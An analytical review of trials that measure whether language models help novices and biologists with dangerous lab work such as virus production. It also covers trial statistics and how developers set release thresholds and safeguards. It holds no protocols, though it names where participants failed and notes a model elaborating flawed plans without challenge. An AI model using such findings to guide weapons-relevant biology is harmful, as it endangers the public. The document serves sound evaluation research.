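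The same people tended to succeed at several tasks. If success at cloning had been unrelated to success at virus production, about two people in each group would have managed both. At least four did in the model group, and at least five in the control group. Differences in ability probably explain part of this. In cell culture, scoring one standard deviation higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning was associated with 1.9 times the odds of success. The odds were about 1.8 times as high in the model group as in the control group, so access to the models made roughly as much difference as one standard deviation on the reasoning test.

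By chance, fifteen members of the model group had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with seven in the control group. The groups had similar biology experience, and Hong and colleagues judged them well balanced overall. If the extra education mattered, it probably made the models look slightly more useful than they were.

The cell culture task provides the best evidence that the models helped. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7 percent of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5 percent of those without (*p* = 0.025). This comparison is less reliable than the one that includes everyone, because people may stop attending when the work goes badly, and selecting by attendance can make the groups less alike. There is no obvious sign that this happened, since 64 people in each group attended enough sessions.

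The model group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average. This average counts people who attended to the end without succeeding as if they had taken the whole trial, so a group can look faster just because more of its members succeed. Suppose everyone who succeeds does so on day 30 of a 53-day trial. If five people in ten succeed, the average is 41.5 days. If seven do, it is 36.9, although nobody worked any faster. Some evidence does suggest that models made people more efficient, since the median number of attempts was three with models and four without. In the pipette exercise, it was five with models and eight without.

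### Progress through the steps

Hong and colleagues also divided the four tasks after the pipette exercise into 22 steps, counting the start of each task as its first step. For 21 of these steps, the share of people who completed the step was larger in the model group than in the other group. Active Site's own summary reports this for 16 of 17 steps, with the same exception, the final step of cloning. Statistical models of how far people progressed put the probability that access to the language models helped at 81 to 96 percent, depending on the task.

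Leading at 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than leading on 21 independent measures would be, because anyone who never starts a task also misses all its later steps. A group in which more people start will therefore tend to stay ahead even if the models don't help afterwards. The lead also depends on how the researchers define the steps. The registered intermediate goal for virus production was five times as demanding as the corresponding step in this analysis, and ten people in each group reached it.

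The cloning task shows that early progress may not lead to success. Twenty-two people with models produced at least one acceptable piece of DNA, compared with 18 in the control group. But only 12 of the model group went on to produce both required pieces without errors, compared with 14 of the control group. An eight-week trial can't show whether the people who had got further would have finished with more time or remained stuck at a step where the models couldn't help.

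### How people used the models

People in the model group sent an average of 23 prompts a day and spent more time with the models than with any single website, yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold a pipette, and Hong and colleagues suggest that this kind of knowledge may be easier to convey by demonstration than in text. About 40 percent of the model group never uploaded an image, so the models had no pictures of those participants' work.

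Heavier use of the models did not predict success at cell culture. People whose use was one standard deviation above average had 1.39 times the odds of success, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73, so the data are compatible with heavy users doing much better or somewhat worse. This comparison could also hide a benefit, because people who are struggling have more reason to ask for help. To find out whether more use helps, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to extra training or practice with the models.

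Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration throughout, so Hong and colleagues attribute the model users' disappointment to the models rather than to the difficulty of the work. That seems likely, but people's opinions of a model are a poor measure of how useful it is. The model group still did better at cell culture, despite losing confidence in the models.

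### Changes to the success criteria

The team changed three criteria after the trial had begun.

| When | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Day 2 | Added an easier pipette standard for moving on to later tasks | Few people met the original standard |
| Before anyone submitted a cloning sample | Cut the required amount of DNA to a fifth | The supplied kit could not produce the original amount |
| After the trial ended, but before unblinding | Cut the required amount of virus to a fifth | The original goal was unrealistic with the small amounts of DNA supplied |

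The last change raises the most concern because it came after participants had finished their work and affects virus production, which is part of the main outcome. The people who chose the new threshold did not know who had used a model, so they could not easily have favoured either group. The change could still have altered the result by chance, because only nine participants completed the core tasks and a few people near the threshold could affect it. Publishing the results under both thresholds would show whether it did.

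Before unblinding, the team also replaced the registered *z*-test with Fisher's exact test. The *z*-test relies on an approximation that works badly when successes are rare, so the change made sense for the main outcome. It was less necessary for cell culture, where 95 people succeeded. In its simplest form, the *z*-test would have given a *p*-value of about 0.042 for cell culture, just under the usual 0.05 threshold, while Fisher's test gave 0.059. The evidence is almost the same either way, so calling the result "significant" or "not significant" exaggerates the difference. Cell culture was also one of four individual tasks that the team tested without correcting for multiple comparisons, so neither figure is strong evidence of an effect.

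### Why high test scores did not carry over

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that novices with models were several times as accurate as those without. The laboratory trial used similar models but found at most a modest benefit. Some gap was likely, given how the studies differ. Web searches were little help with some of the questions in the in silico study, while laboratory participants could learn from failure. In cloning, for example, they could send samples for analysis every day and get results within 24 hours. This helped both groups, and the control group could use it to correct mistakes that a model might have caught.

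The results for individual tasks fit poorly with tacit knowledge, the most common explanation for the gap. More than half of the control group succeeded at cell culture, which people expected to be hard for novices because it depends on sterile technique and judging cells by eye. The model group did better still. But the model group did no better than the control group at cloning, which involves more analysis at a computer and so should suit a language model. Hong and colleagues found that the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials. People with models made their first request for materials sooner, but they were no more likely to request the correct ones.

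*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by SecureBio and RAND, examined this problem more closely using the model group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. The original trial had recorded that 60 people in this group requested materials for cloning and 56 requested the correct ones, but only 12 completed the task. Many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones, so hands-on skill may not have been the main obstacle, as the trial's figures had seemed to show.

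| People in the model group | Number |
|---|---|
| Requested any materials for cloning | 60 |
| Recorded in the original trial as requesting the correct ones | 56 |
| Used the correct DNA in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 29 people whose final approach could have worked, 12 (41 percent) succeeded. Based on the original figures, the rate would appear to be 21 percent. About half of the people who requested materials therefore failed to choose a workable approach, a knowledge problem that better advice might solve. The other obstacle would remain, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable approach still failed.

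The 41 percent success rate may be too high for the rest of the group, because people who chose the right approach may also have been more careful at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know how the others would have done. If all 60 had chosen a workable approach and 41 percent of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the model group would have completed the task, or 32 percent, compared with 18 percent of the control group. As a rough upper estimate, the risk ratio would then have been about 1.8, instead of the observed 0.85.

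This calculation assumes that better models would not have helped with the bench work, and that the control group would have done no better. It also doesn't show how many of the wrong choices the models caused. A participant might have ignored correct advice or given the model too little information. Applying the same analysis to the control group's notebooks would show whether people with models made wrong choices more often than people without them. If both groups made them equally often, the models may have neither helped nor harmed.

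Novices in the laboratory may also not know how to get good answers from a model, because they have to write their own questions. Hong and colleagues suspect that four hours of training in using language models was not enough. This explanation overlaps with the explanation that models give wrong advice, since a model may answer a question correctly only when it is precise. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models handled poor prompts much worse than 2026 models do. A model that gives good answers to poorly written questions could therefore increase uplift even without more knowledge of biology.

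A commentary, *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), concludes from the laboratory trial and the computer-based study that the intellectual barriers to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones. This is a reasonable comparison of the two headline results, but the reanalysis complicates it, because about half of those who got as far as requesting materials for cloning then made the wrong choices, which is an intellectual failure. If the commentary is right about the direction of change, a new trial should find that newer models help most with tasks like cloning, where the 2025 models appear to have failed at the planning stage.

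### Newer models and trained people

As of 6 November 2026, there was no known published laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. Most of Active Site's trial took place before participants got access to GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, which left them only about two weeks to use it. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found in the transcripts, and expect that future trials could find more uplift. Testing new models on old conversations is a quick way to look for improvement, but it can't reproduce a whole trial, because a better first answer would change what the participant did and asked next.

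Researchers have also begun testing whether models can interpret messy experimental results. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data. Interpreting such data could help someone find out why an experiment failed. But in these tasks the model already has the data, while a novice must first run the experiment and record the right things.

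A trial with trained people would have to start from a higher baseline. Active Site suggests extending its method to PhD students, who already know how to handle the equipment and might lose less time to bad advice. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report in which Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. That finding covers working scientists' ordinary use of AI, so it doesn't show what they could do with a model on an unfamiliar task.

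*From Protocol to Pipette* proposes a different kind of trial, in which a novice designs an experiment with a model and trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. This would remove much of the hands-on difficulty, so the result would depend mainly on the quality of the design. Such a trial would be relevant to the risk from attackers who can hire technicians or send work to a commercial laboratory without arousing suspicion. It would still need a control group that designs experiments without a model, because the staff might quietly correct mistakes in both groups' designs.

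Time is a greater obstacle to repeating these trials than cost. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models and helped lead the research, estimates that Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, compared with $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Unlike these written tests, which can be reused on every new model, a trial needs new participants each time. Active Site's trial took four people more than a year, but METR thinks that later trials could be faster now that researchers have experience of running them. The Los Alamos researchers suggest using occasional large trials to find out where models help people, then developing tests of those points for every new model. The cloning task would be a good place to start, because the notebooks already show which choices led to failure.

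## Reading small samples, rare successes and null results

The main result of Active Site's laboratory trial, a risk ratio of 0.79, depends on the nine people who completed all three core tasks, four with models and five without. Two more successes in the model group would have raised the ratio to 1.18. Active Site acknowledges in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants can swing the result.

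The *p*-value of 0.759 was calculated on the assumption that the models had no effect, so it does not mean there is a 76 percent chance that they were useless.

A 95 percent confidence interval is more informative. If researchers repeated a trial many times, about 95 percent of the intervals they calculated would contain the true effect, so people usually read an interval as the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. Hong and colleagues report an interval from 0.24 to 2.62 for the risk ratio, which means the data are compatible with models cutting novices' success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

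"No significant difference" means only that the data are compatible with no effect, and they may also be compatible with an effect large enough to matter. With five successes in the control group, the model group would have needed 13, or 2.6 times the control group's rate, for a significant result. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues recommends estimating the size of an effect instead of relying only on a test of its direction.

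### Why the trial had too little power

Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Hong and colleagues planned for 90 percent power, which required about 75 people in each group, assuming that access to models raised the success rate from 18.8 to 40.4 percent. They based these rates on pilot simulations of the three core tasks.

| Task | Planned, internet only | Planned, with models | Observed, internet only | Observed, with models |
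|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18.4% | 15.6% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 11.8% | 18.2% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The planned control success rate was nearly right for cell culture, but the planned rates for cloning and virus production were more than three times the actual rates. Using the control group's actual success rate, Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about 36 percent power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. The control group had five successes and 71 failures, so doubling the odds would mean ten successes for every 71 failures, a success rate of 12.3 percent. If models had nearly doubled the number of novices who succeeded, the trial would have failed to detect the effect almost two times in three.

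Suppose someone initially thought that no effect and a doubling of the odds were equally likely. If they learned only that the result was not significant, they should raise their probability of no effect from 50 to 60 percent (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.64)). With 90 percent power, the same result would have raised it to 90 percent.

A standard approximation gives the number of people needed in each group:

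*n* = (*z*<sub>α</sub> + *z*<sub>β</sub>)² × [*p*<sub>C</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>C</sub>) + *p*<sub>M</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>M</sub>)] ÷ (*p*<sub>M</sub> − *p*<sub>C</sub>)²

Here *z*<sub>α</sub> is 1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5 percent level, and *z*<sub>β</sub> is 0.842 for 80 percent power. To detect a rise from 6.6 to 12.3 percent:

*n* ≈ 6.18 × 0.170 ÷ 0.00333 ≈ 315

That is about four times as many people as Active Site had in each group. Fisher's exact test, which the team used, is stricter and would need about 350. A two-sided test would need about 400 by the same formula.

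Much of this is because people rarely succeed at the task. If half the control group had succeeded, doubling the odds would have raised the rate to 67 percent, and 105 people in each group would have been enough. Researchers can make success more common by choosing an easier task or running the trial for longer, as Hong and colleagues suggest. But an easier task may no longer resemble what an attacker would have to do.

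### What forecasters expected

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report on a survey of 77 people who predicted the result before it was known. The respondents were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The table compares their median forecasts of success at all three core tasks with the result.

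| | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| 95 percent confidence interval for the result | 3% to 14% | 2% to 13% |

The data are compatible with the overall forecast of 12 percent for the control group, but not with the forecast of 27 percent for the model group. Even the superforecasters' 16 percent is too high. So the trial gives fairly good evidence that people overestimated how well novices with models would do, although it can't show whether the models helped a little.

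The virologists overestimated the success rates most, but they expected models to make a smaller relative difference than the superforecasters did. Dividing the median forecasts gives a risk ratio of about 1.3 for virologists and 2 for superforecasters. So which group was more accurate depends partly on whether one compares success rates or uplift. The groups were small, and Parry and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between them.

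Hong and colleagues cite research showing that forecasters overestimate effects in social science studies too. Researchers who base their sample size on experts' expectations will therefore tend to recruit too few people. A larger pilot gives a better estimate of the control group's success rate, but a pilot with few people has the same problem as a small trial.

After learning the result, forecasters predicted that 7 percent of the model group would succeed in a repeat with 2026 models, and 11 percent in a repeat in 2030. If the control rate stayed at 6.6 percent, a trial of the same size would have only about a 25 percent chance of detecting a rise to 11 percent, so the 2030 repeat would probably find no significant difference even if the forecast were right. The same trial would have about an 86 percent chance of detecting a rise of 15 percentage points, which METR gives as an example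 of a larger effect that future trials might find.

### Getting more information from the same participants

Researchers who can't recruit hundreds more people can learn more from each participant by also recording intermediate milestones. More people usually reach a milestone than complete the task, so milestones can reveal a difference that final success is too rare to show. Hong and colleagues registered one for each task after the pipette exercise.

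| Milestone | Internet only | With models | Risk ratio (95 percent confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 64.5% | 75.3% | 1.17 (0.95 to 1.46) |
| Molecular cloning | 23.7% | 28.6% | 1.21 (0.71 to 2.06) |
| Virus production | 13.2% | 13.0% | 0.99 (0.44 to 2.19) |
| Measuring RNA | 9.2% | 18.2% | 1.97 (0.87 to 4.55) |

The interval for cell culture is narrow enough to make a large benefit unlikely at that milestone. The other intervals are much wider because fewer people reached those milestones. In virus production, ten people with models reached the milestone but 14 succeeded at the whole task, so the milestone was hardly an intermediate step, which a pilot could have revealed.

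The drawback of milestones is that an early lead may not last, as the cloning task showed. Hong and colleagues combined all the steps of a task in a statistical model that assumes access to language models changes the odds of passing each step by the same factor, an assumption that fits cloning poorly.

Recording when people succeed also adds information, because a comparison of final success rates treats someone who finishes cell culture in week three the same as someone who finishes in week eight. Half the model group had succeeded at cell culture by day 31, compared with day 45 for the control group. The log-rank test, which compares the timing of successes throughout the trial, gave a *p*-value of 0.012, while the comparison of final success rates gave 0.059.

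But timing data can't make up for a lack of successes. For the three core tasks together, the average time to success, counted up to the end of the trial, was about 52 days in both groups because almost everyone had still not succeeded by the last day. Participants could also work on several tasks at once, so someone who put off cell culture to work on cloning would appear slow at cell culture.

### Pooling the tasks

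Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which starts with a prior, a range of values considered plausible before seeing the data, and updates it with the results. A 95 percent credible interval contains the true value with 95 percent probability if the model and its prior are reasonable.

The study's statistical model estimates each participant's skill and the effect of language models on each task. It also uses partial pooling, which pulls the estimates for the tasks towards each other, especially where a task has few successes and its own result is unreliable. This lets the analysis use 279 successes across five tasks instead of only the nine people who completed the core sequence.

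| Quantity | Risk ratio | 95 percent interval | Probability that models help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core tasks, observed | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 (confidence) | Not estimated |
| Core tasks, pooled model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 (credible) | 77.8% |
| A new task of a similar kind, pooled model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 (credible) | 85.5% |

For the core tasks, pooling changed the model group's apparent disadvantage into an apparent benefit, because that group did better at four of the five individual tasks. The estimate of 1.42 is for a hypothetical task similar to those in the trial. Both credible intervals include 1, so the data are still consistent with no benefit.

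Two of the intervals both end at 2.62, but this is a coincidence, and neither figure confirms the other. One interval describes the nine people who completed the core tasks, and the other is a prediction for a task that nobody attempted.

Pooling gains precision by assuming that the tasks are alike enough for results on one to inform estimates for the others. More than three-quarters of the 279 successes came from the pipette exercise and cell culture, the two tasks novices found easiest. If models help with those but not with cloning, a pooled average may be a poor guide to whether someone could finish the hardest part of the work. Five tasks also give little basis for predicting results on a new one.

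The team chose this model after seeing the data, using cross-validation to compare how well four candidates predicted results left out when fitting them. Models that allowed for differences in participants' skill did clearly better, but pooling the tasks scored about the same (−309.0) as treating them separately (−310.8, where higher is better). The four models gave broadly similar pooled estimates but differed on individual tasks. The estimate of 1.42 is therefore a reasonable starting point for planning another trial, but it is weaker evidence than it would be if the team had registered the model beforehand.

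### One person in a group of ten

In a small study that scores plans or answers, a single unusual participant can create a difference between groups or hide one. Suppose ten people in a control group score 6, 8, 8, 10, 10, 10, 10, 12, 12 and 14, an average of 10. The table shows how the comparison with a model group changes if the best person in one group scores 64.

| True effect of the model | Unusual score | Control mean | Model mean | Difference in means | Difference in medians |
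|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 64 in the model group | 10 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Everyone gains 5 | None | 10 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Everyone gains 5 | 64 in the control group | 15 | 15 | 0 | 5 |

The second and third rows have the same means, but the evidence in the third is much stronger. Everyone in that row improved, and the difference is highly significant. In the second row, one person accounts for the whole difference, which is not significant on a standard test because the outlier also makes the scores much more variable. This is why one high score with Kimi K3 was such weak evidence about Beam.

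Outliers have little effect on the median and rank-based tests, but these methods can hide the most important result. If a model enables one novice in ten to write an excellent plan and does nothing for the others, the median won't change, though the model may be dangerous. Researchers should therefore publish every score, report the result with and without the outlier, and read the conversation logs of the participant who produced it. They may find that the model supplied the crucial idea, or that the participant already knew it. They should also state in their registered plan how they will treat outliers.

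When the outcome is success or failure, groups of ten reveal even less. If nobody in the control group succeeds, at least four people in the model group must succeed for a one-sided Fisher's test to be significant. If nobody succeeds with the model either, the true success rate could still be quite high. With no successes among *n* people, the highest rate that the data don't exclude at the 95 percent level is:

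upper limit = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

When nobody in a group completes the task, the one-sided 95 percent upper confidence limit on the success rate is 26 percent for ten people, 4 percent for 77 and 1 percent for 300. For larger groups, 3 ÷ *n* is a good approximation, where *n* is the number of people.

### Testing whether an effect is small enough

Active Site designed its trial to test whether models help. A study meant to reassure people needs a different test, in which researchers first set the largest effect they would tolerate and then check whether the data rule out an effect that large or larger. Medical researchers use the same reasoning in non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is at worst slightly less effective than an existing one.

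Suppose an effect is intolerable if it at least doubles the success rate. Researchers can then declare the effect tolerable only if the whole confidence interval for the risk ratio lies below 2. The intervals in this table are invented, except for Active Site's.

| 95 percent confidence interval | Do the data show that the model helps? | Do they rule out a doubling? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 1.6 | No | Yes |
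| 0.24 to 2.62 (Active Site) | No | No |
| 1.1 to 1.7 | Yes | Yes |
| 2.2 to 4.5 | Yes | No, the model at least doubles success |

Active Site's data rule out a tripling but not a doubling. A summary would report both of the first two rows as "no significant difference", although only the first is reassuring. In the third row, the model's effect is significant but within the limit.

The limit also has to make sense if the control group does worse than expected. Active Site's confidence interval for the change in success rate ran from a fall of 9.9 percentage points to a rise of 6.9, so the trial would have passed a limit of 10 points. But a rise of 6.9 points would more than double the control group's observed success rate of 6.6 percent. A team that expected a rate of 18.8 percent might have considered 10 points a modest increase. Stating the limit as both a ratio and a difference would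 prevent an unexpectedly hard task from making the test too easy to pass.

When success is rare, this kind of reassurance requires a large sample. These are the approximate sample sizes for an 80 percent chance of excluding the limit, assuming a 6.6 percent success rate in the control group and a one-sided test at the 5 percent level.

| Effect to exclude | True risk ratio | People in each group |
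|---|---|---|
| Tripling | 1.0 | 150 |
| Doubling | 1.0 | 370 |
| Doubling | 1.42 | 1,260 |

If the model provides a real but tolerable benefit, the trial must be much larger, because the true effect is closer to the limit. Active Site's trial cost about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, a trial with 370 people in each group would cost about $9.2 million, though the actual cost would probably be lower, since METR reports that most of the costs were fixed.

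### Errors that more participants can't fix

A confidence interval accounts for chance but not for faults in the study's design or conduct. For example, if people in the control group secretly use a chatbot, this can hide a benefit from the model being tested. Such a fault is more dangerous in a trial meant to show that the model doesn't help than in one meant to show that it does, because it favors the result the researchers hope for. A larger sample doesn't remove the bias and only makes the misleading result look more certain.

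Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) collected such problems for *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, a RAND working paper, by interviewing 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. The studies the interviewees discussed had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. A later version of the paper groups the problems under nine headings. The right-hand column gives one way each could make a finding of no effect misleading.

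| Problem | How it could mislead |
|---|---|
| The tasks cover only some routes to harm | The model helps on a route that nobody tested |
| The control group has the wrong tools | It gets help that a real attacker would lack |
| Participants differ from attackers | They give up where an attacker would persist |
| Skill with AI varies and changes | People do better with the same model a year later |
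| The model changes during the study | Some participants get a weaker version or more refusals |
| Control participants use AI or learn from those who do | The difference between the groups shrinks |
| Participants know whether they have AI | Those with it may expect too much and check too little |
| The published account leaves out details | Readers can't tell what the study could have detected |
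| Readers apply the result to other models or later years | A newer model helps where the old one didn't |

The problem most specific to AI is that the model may change while a study is under way. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that a public model had begun refusing more requests while the expert's team was designing an experiment, although the model's name stayed the same. If participants get different versions at the same time, the trial no longer compares a single model with no model. If everyone changes version together, the comparison remains fair, but the result is an average over several versions. Paskov and colleagues propose that developers keep a fixed version available until the study ends, which depends on the developers' cooperation.

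Researchers can also test whether a trial could detect help at all, for example by adding a third group that has no model but can question an experienced biologist. If this group does much better than the control group, the task and measurements can detect useful advice. If it does no better, and the model also makes no difference, the trial is weak evidence that the model is safe, because good human advice had no measurable effect either. The extra group would require money and the biologists' time, but it could be smaller than the others if the researchers expect expert help to have a large effect.

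## From trial results to release decisions

According to METR, developers typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and releasing it. The trials they run themselves are therefore small and usually involve only written work. Anthropic reports several in its system cards, documents that describe how a developer tested a new model. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one such trial by Anthropic and none by six other developers, although OpenAI and Meta had run exercises with earlier models.

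### Anthropic's series of trials

To test Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic hired participants through two outside companies. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the model group also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric.

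Later trials used biologists with PhDs but no background in biological weapons or defence. They had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for producing a virus from synthetic DNA. The rubric had 96 points and listed 18 critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail.

| Model | Participants with the model | Internet-only participants | Task | Average score compared with the internet-only group |
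|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Group of 8 to 10 | Group of 8 to 10 | Plan for acquiring a weapon | 2.53 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 10 | 11 | Virus protocol | 1.97 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | 12 | 6 | Virus protocol | 1.7 times (0.64 against 0.37 of the available marks) |

In its card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes the difference from the internet-only group as statistically significant. It also compares several models by their users' average number of critical failures, which was 4.3 with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with Opus 4.5. People did worse with Opus 4.6 than with the older Opus 4.5, but chance could easily explain that difference in groups of ten. The Opus 4.5 participants also had four days to use their 16 hours, while the others had three.

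Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write protocols by itself, using software tools. Its five attempts averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the biologists who worked with it averaged. So the biologists' expertise doesn't seem to have added much to what the model could do alone, at least in writing protocols.

### What a ratio of scores means

The figures in the last column of the table compare average marks:

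score ratio = average score in the model group ÷ average score in the control group

A score ratio of 2.53 means that plans written with Opus 4 earned about two and a half times as many marks as those written without it. A risk ratio would instead compare the shares of people who wrote a workable plan. Scores can rise without any more people succeeding. In the Mythos Preview trial, the score ratio was 1.7 even though nobody in any group produced a complete protocol.

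A modest score ratio can also correspond to a large increase in the chance of success, and so in danger. Suppose each of the 18 critical failures is equally likely and independent of the others. At Opus 4.6's average of 6.6 failures, about 0.03 percent of protocols would avoid all 18. At Mythos Preview's average of 4.3, about 0.7 percent would, or roughly 27 times as many. These percentages are only illustrative, because real mistakes tend to occur together.

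The control group's score also limits how high the ratio can go. If people with the internet earn 37 percent of the marks, the ratio can't exceed 2.7, because nobody can score more than 100 percent. As web resources improve, the ratio will tend to fall even if people with the model do better than before.

This may have happened in Anthropic's series. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview card, gives 0.27 as the lowest average score, for a control group, and 0.68 as the highest, for the model working alone. The card includes two control groups, one of them from the earlier Opus 4.5 trial. That earlier group probably scored 0.27. If it had scored 0.37, people with Opus 4.5, who scored 1.97 times as high as their control group, would have averaged 0.73, which is above the highest average. If it scored 0.27, they averaged about 0.53.

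| Trial | Internet only | With the model | Difference | Score ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (inferred scores) | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 1.97 |
| Mythos Preview | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 1.73 |

The ratio fell, although people scored higher with the newer model and the difference in marks hardly changed. Someone who read only the three published ratios (2.53, 1.97 and 1.7) might conclude that Anthropic's models were becoming less helpful. The first ratio also isn't comparable with the others, because it comes from a different task and different participants.

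### From a score to a threshold

To limit risk by limiting the score ratio, a company has to assume a relationship between marks and successful attacks, for instance that doubling the marks doubles the successes. Nobody has established such a relationship. Anthropic combined the Opus 4 trial with red-teaming and several written tests. According to a summary of its *System card*, the company could not rule out that Opus 4 gave enough help to require stronger protections. It therefore released the model under ASL-3, the safeguards it had designed for that level of help.

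For Mythos Preview, Anthropic stated what result from each test it would consider notable.

| Evidence | Notable result | Actual result | Notable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virus protocol trial | Fewer than 1.8 critical failures on average | 4.3 | No |
| Trial of catastrophic scenarios | One plan both much improved by the model and credible | None | No |
| Experts' ratings of the model's help, from 0 to 4 | Median of at least 2 | 2 | Yes |
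| Two long written virology tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.94 | Yes |
| Virology Capabilities Test | At least 0.221, the experts' average | 0.574 | Yes |

The limit of 1.8 is a tenth of the 18 possible critical failures. If failures are again assumed to be independent, about 15 percent of protocols would have no critical failures at that level. But an average can hide the few people who write a working protocol. If two of the twelve biologists had written flawless protocols and the other ten had five critical failures each, the average would have been 4.2, and the result would not have counted as notable. If everyone had exactly one critical failure, the result would have counted, although no protocol would have worked.

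The scenario trial had a better rule for this purpose, because a single dangerous plan was enough to meet it. Ten biologists with PhDs had up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to plan the use of a catastrophic biological agent, and outside experts graded the plans. No plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. Graders noticed that the model sometimes elaborated a participant's unworkable idea without challenging it. Anthropic compared the results with those of earlier models instead of with an internet-only group, so the results don't show how much more the model helped the biologists than the internet alone would have.

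Neither trial reached its benchmark, but Anthropic still applied its strongest protections against known weapons, including real-time classifiers and controls on who can be exempted from them. The company wrote that it was hard to be confident whether the model had crossed the threshold for known weapons, and that its judgements of what models can do increasingly rest on subjective assessment.

The problem with the threshold for novel weapons was its wording. Anthropic concedes that on a very literal reading of its policy, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave expert teams "significant help" simply by making them more productive. It took the threshold to mean something closer to continuous access to a world-leading expert, decided that Mythos Preview fell short, and said it would probably reword the policy. The July 2026 version is closer to that interpretation, since its test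 is whether a model can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The narrower reading is sensible because almost any useful tool would cross the literal threshold, but Anthropic settled on it while assessing a model that met the literal wording.

In June 2026, Anthropic again concluded that its new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, had not reached the threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

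Anthropic judges some models by comparing them with ones it has already assessed. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model did not advance the frontier set by the company's most capable model, and its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 makes a similar comparison with Fable 5. Comparing models this way saves time and is reasonable if the new model is no more capable, but any mistake about the older model carries over to the newer one.

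Developers now decide who can use a model and with what safeguards, as well as whether to release it. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, have identical parameters, according to R&D World. The public can use Fable, which passes flagged questions about life-science research to Opus 5. Selected American organisations can use Mythos through an invitation-only programme. An uplift trial for such a release would need to test each version with the people who can obtain it, and also test the model without safeguards.

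### Acting without proof

OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks with a browser and other tools. In its announcement of the *ChatGPT agent system card*, the company classed the product as High in biology and chemistry, which it called a precautionary approach. It said it had no "definitive evidence" that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. ChatGPT agent was the first product OpenAI had put at this level, and the company classified its GPT-5 reasoning model the same way soon afterwards.

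The classification activated additional safeguards. According to Fortune (2025), these include refusals of suspicious prompts and a system that flags potentially unsafe requests for experts to review. Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote on X that it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the product without such protections (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

The change seems to come from how much doubt OpenAI was willing to accept, not from a jump in test scores. In *ChatGPT Agent*, ailabwatch found that the new product performed much like earlier models such as o3 on OpenAI's tests. OpenAI had released o3 three months earlier without classing it as High.

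OpenAI and Anthropic now both ask whether they can rule out that a model is dangerous, rather than whether it is dangerous. Once models outscored experts on written tests, those tests could no longer rule out danger, and a proper trial would take months. Waiting for proof of danger would have meant releasing the models without protections in the meantime. NTI's *Risky Business* praises OpenAI's decision not to wait as an example of the precaution that emerging technologies require.

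METR's post, by a researcher who helped run Active Site's trial, gives another practical reason to build safeguards before a trial finds danger. Classifiers for weapons-related questions probably took teams of engineers months to build. A company that starts building them only after a trial has found danger must delay its release or go ahead without them. Starting earlier would also let it test the classifiers on real users and reduce the number of legitimate scientific questions they block.

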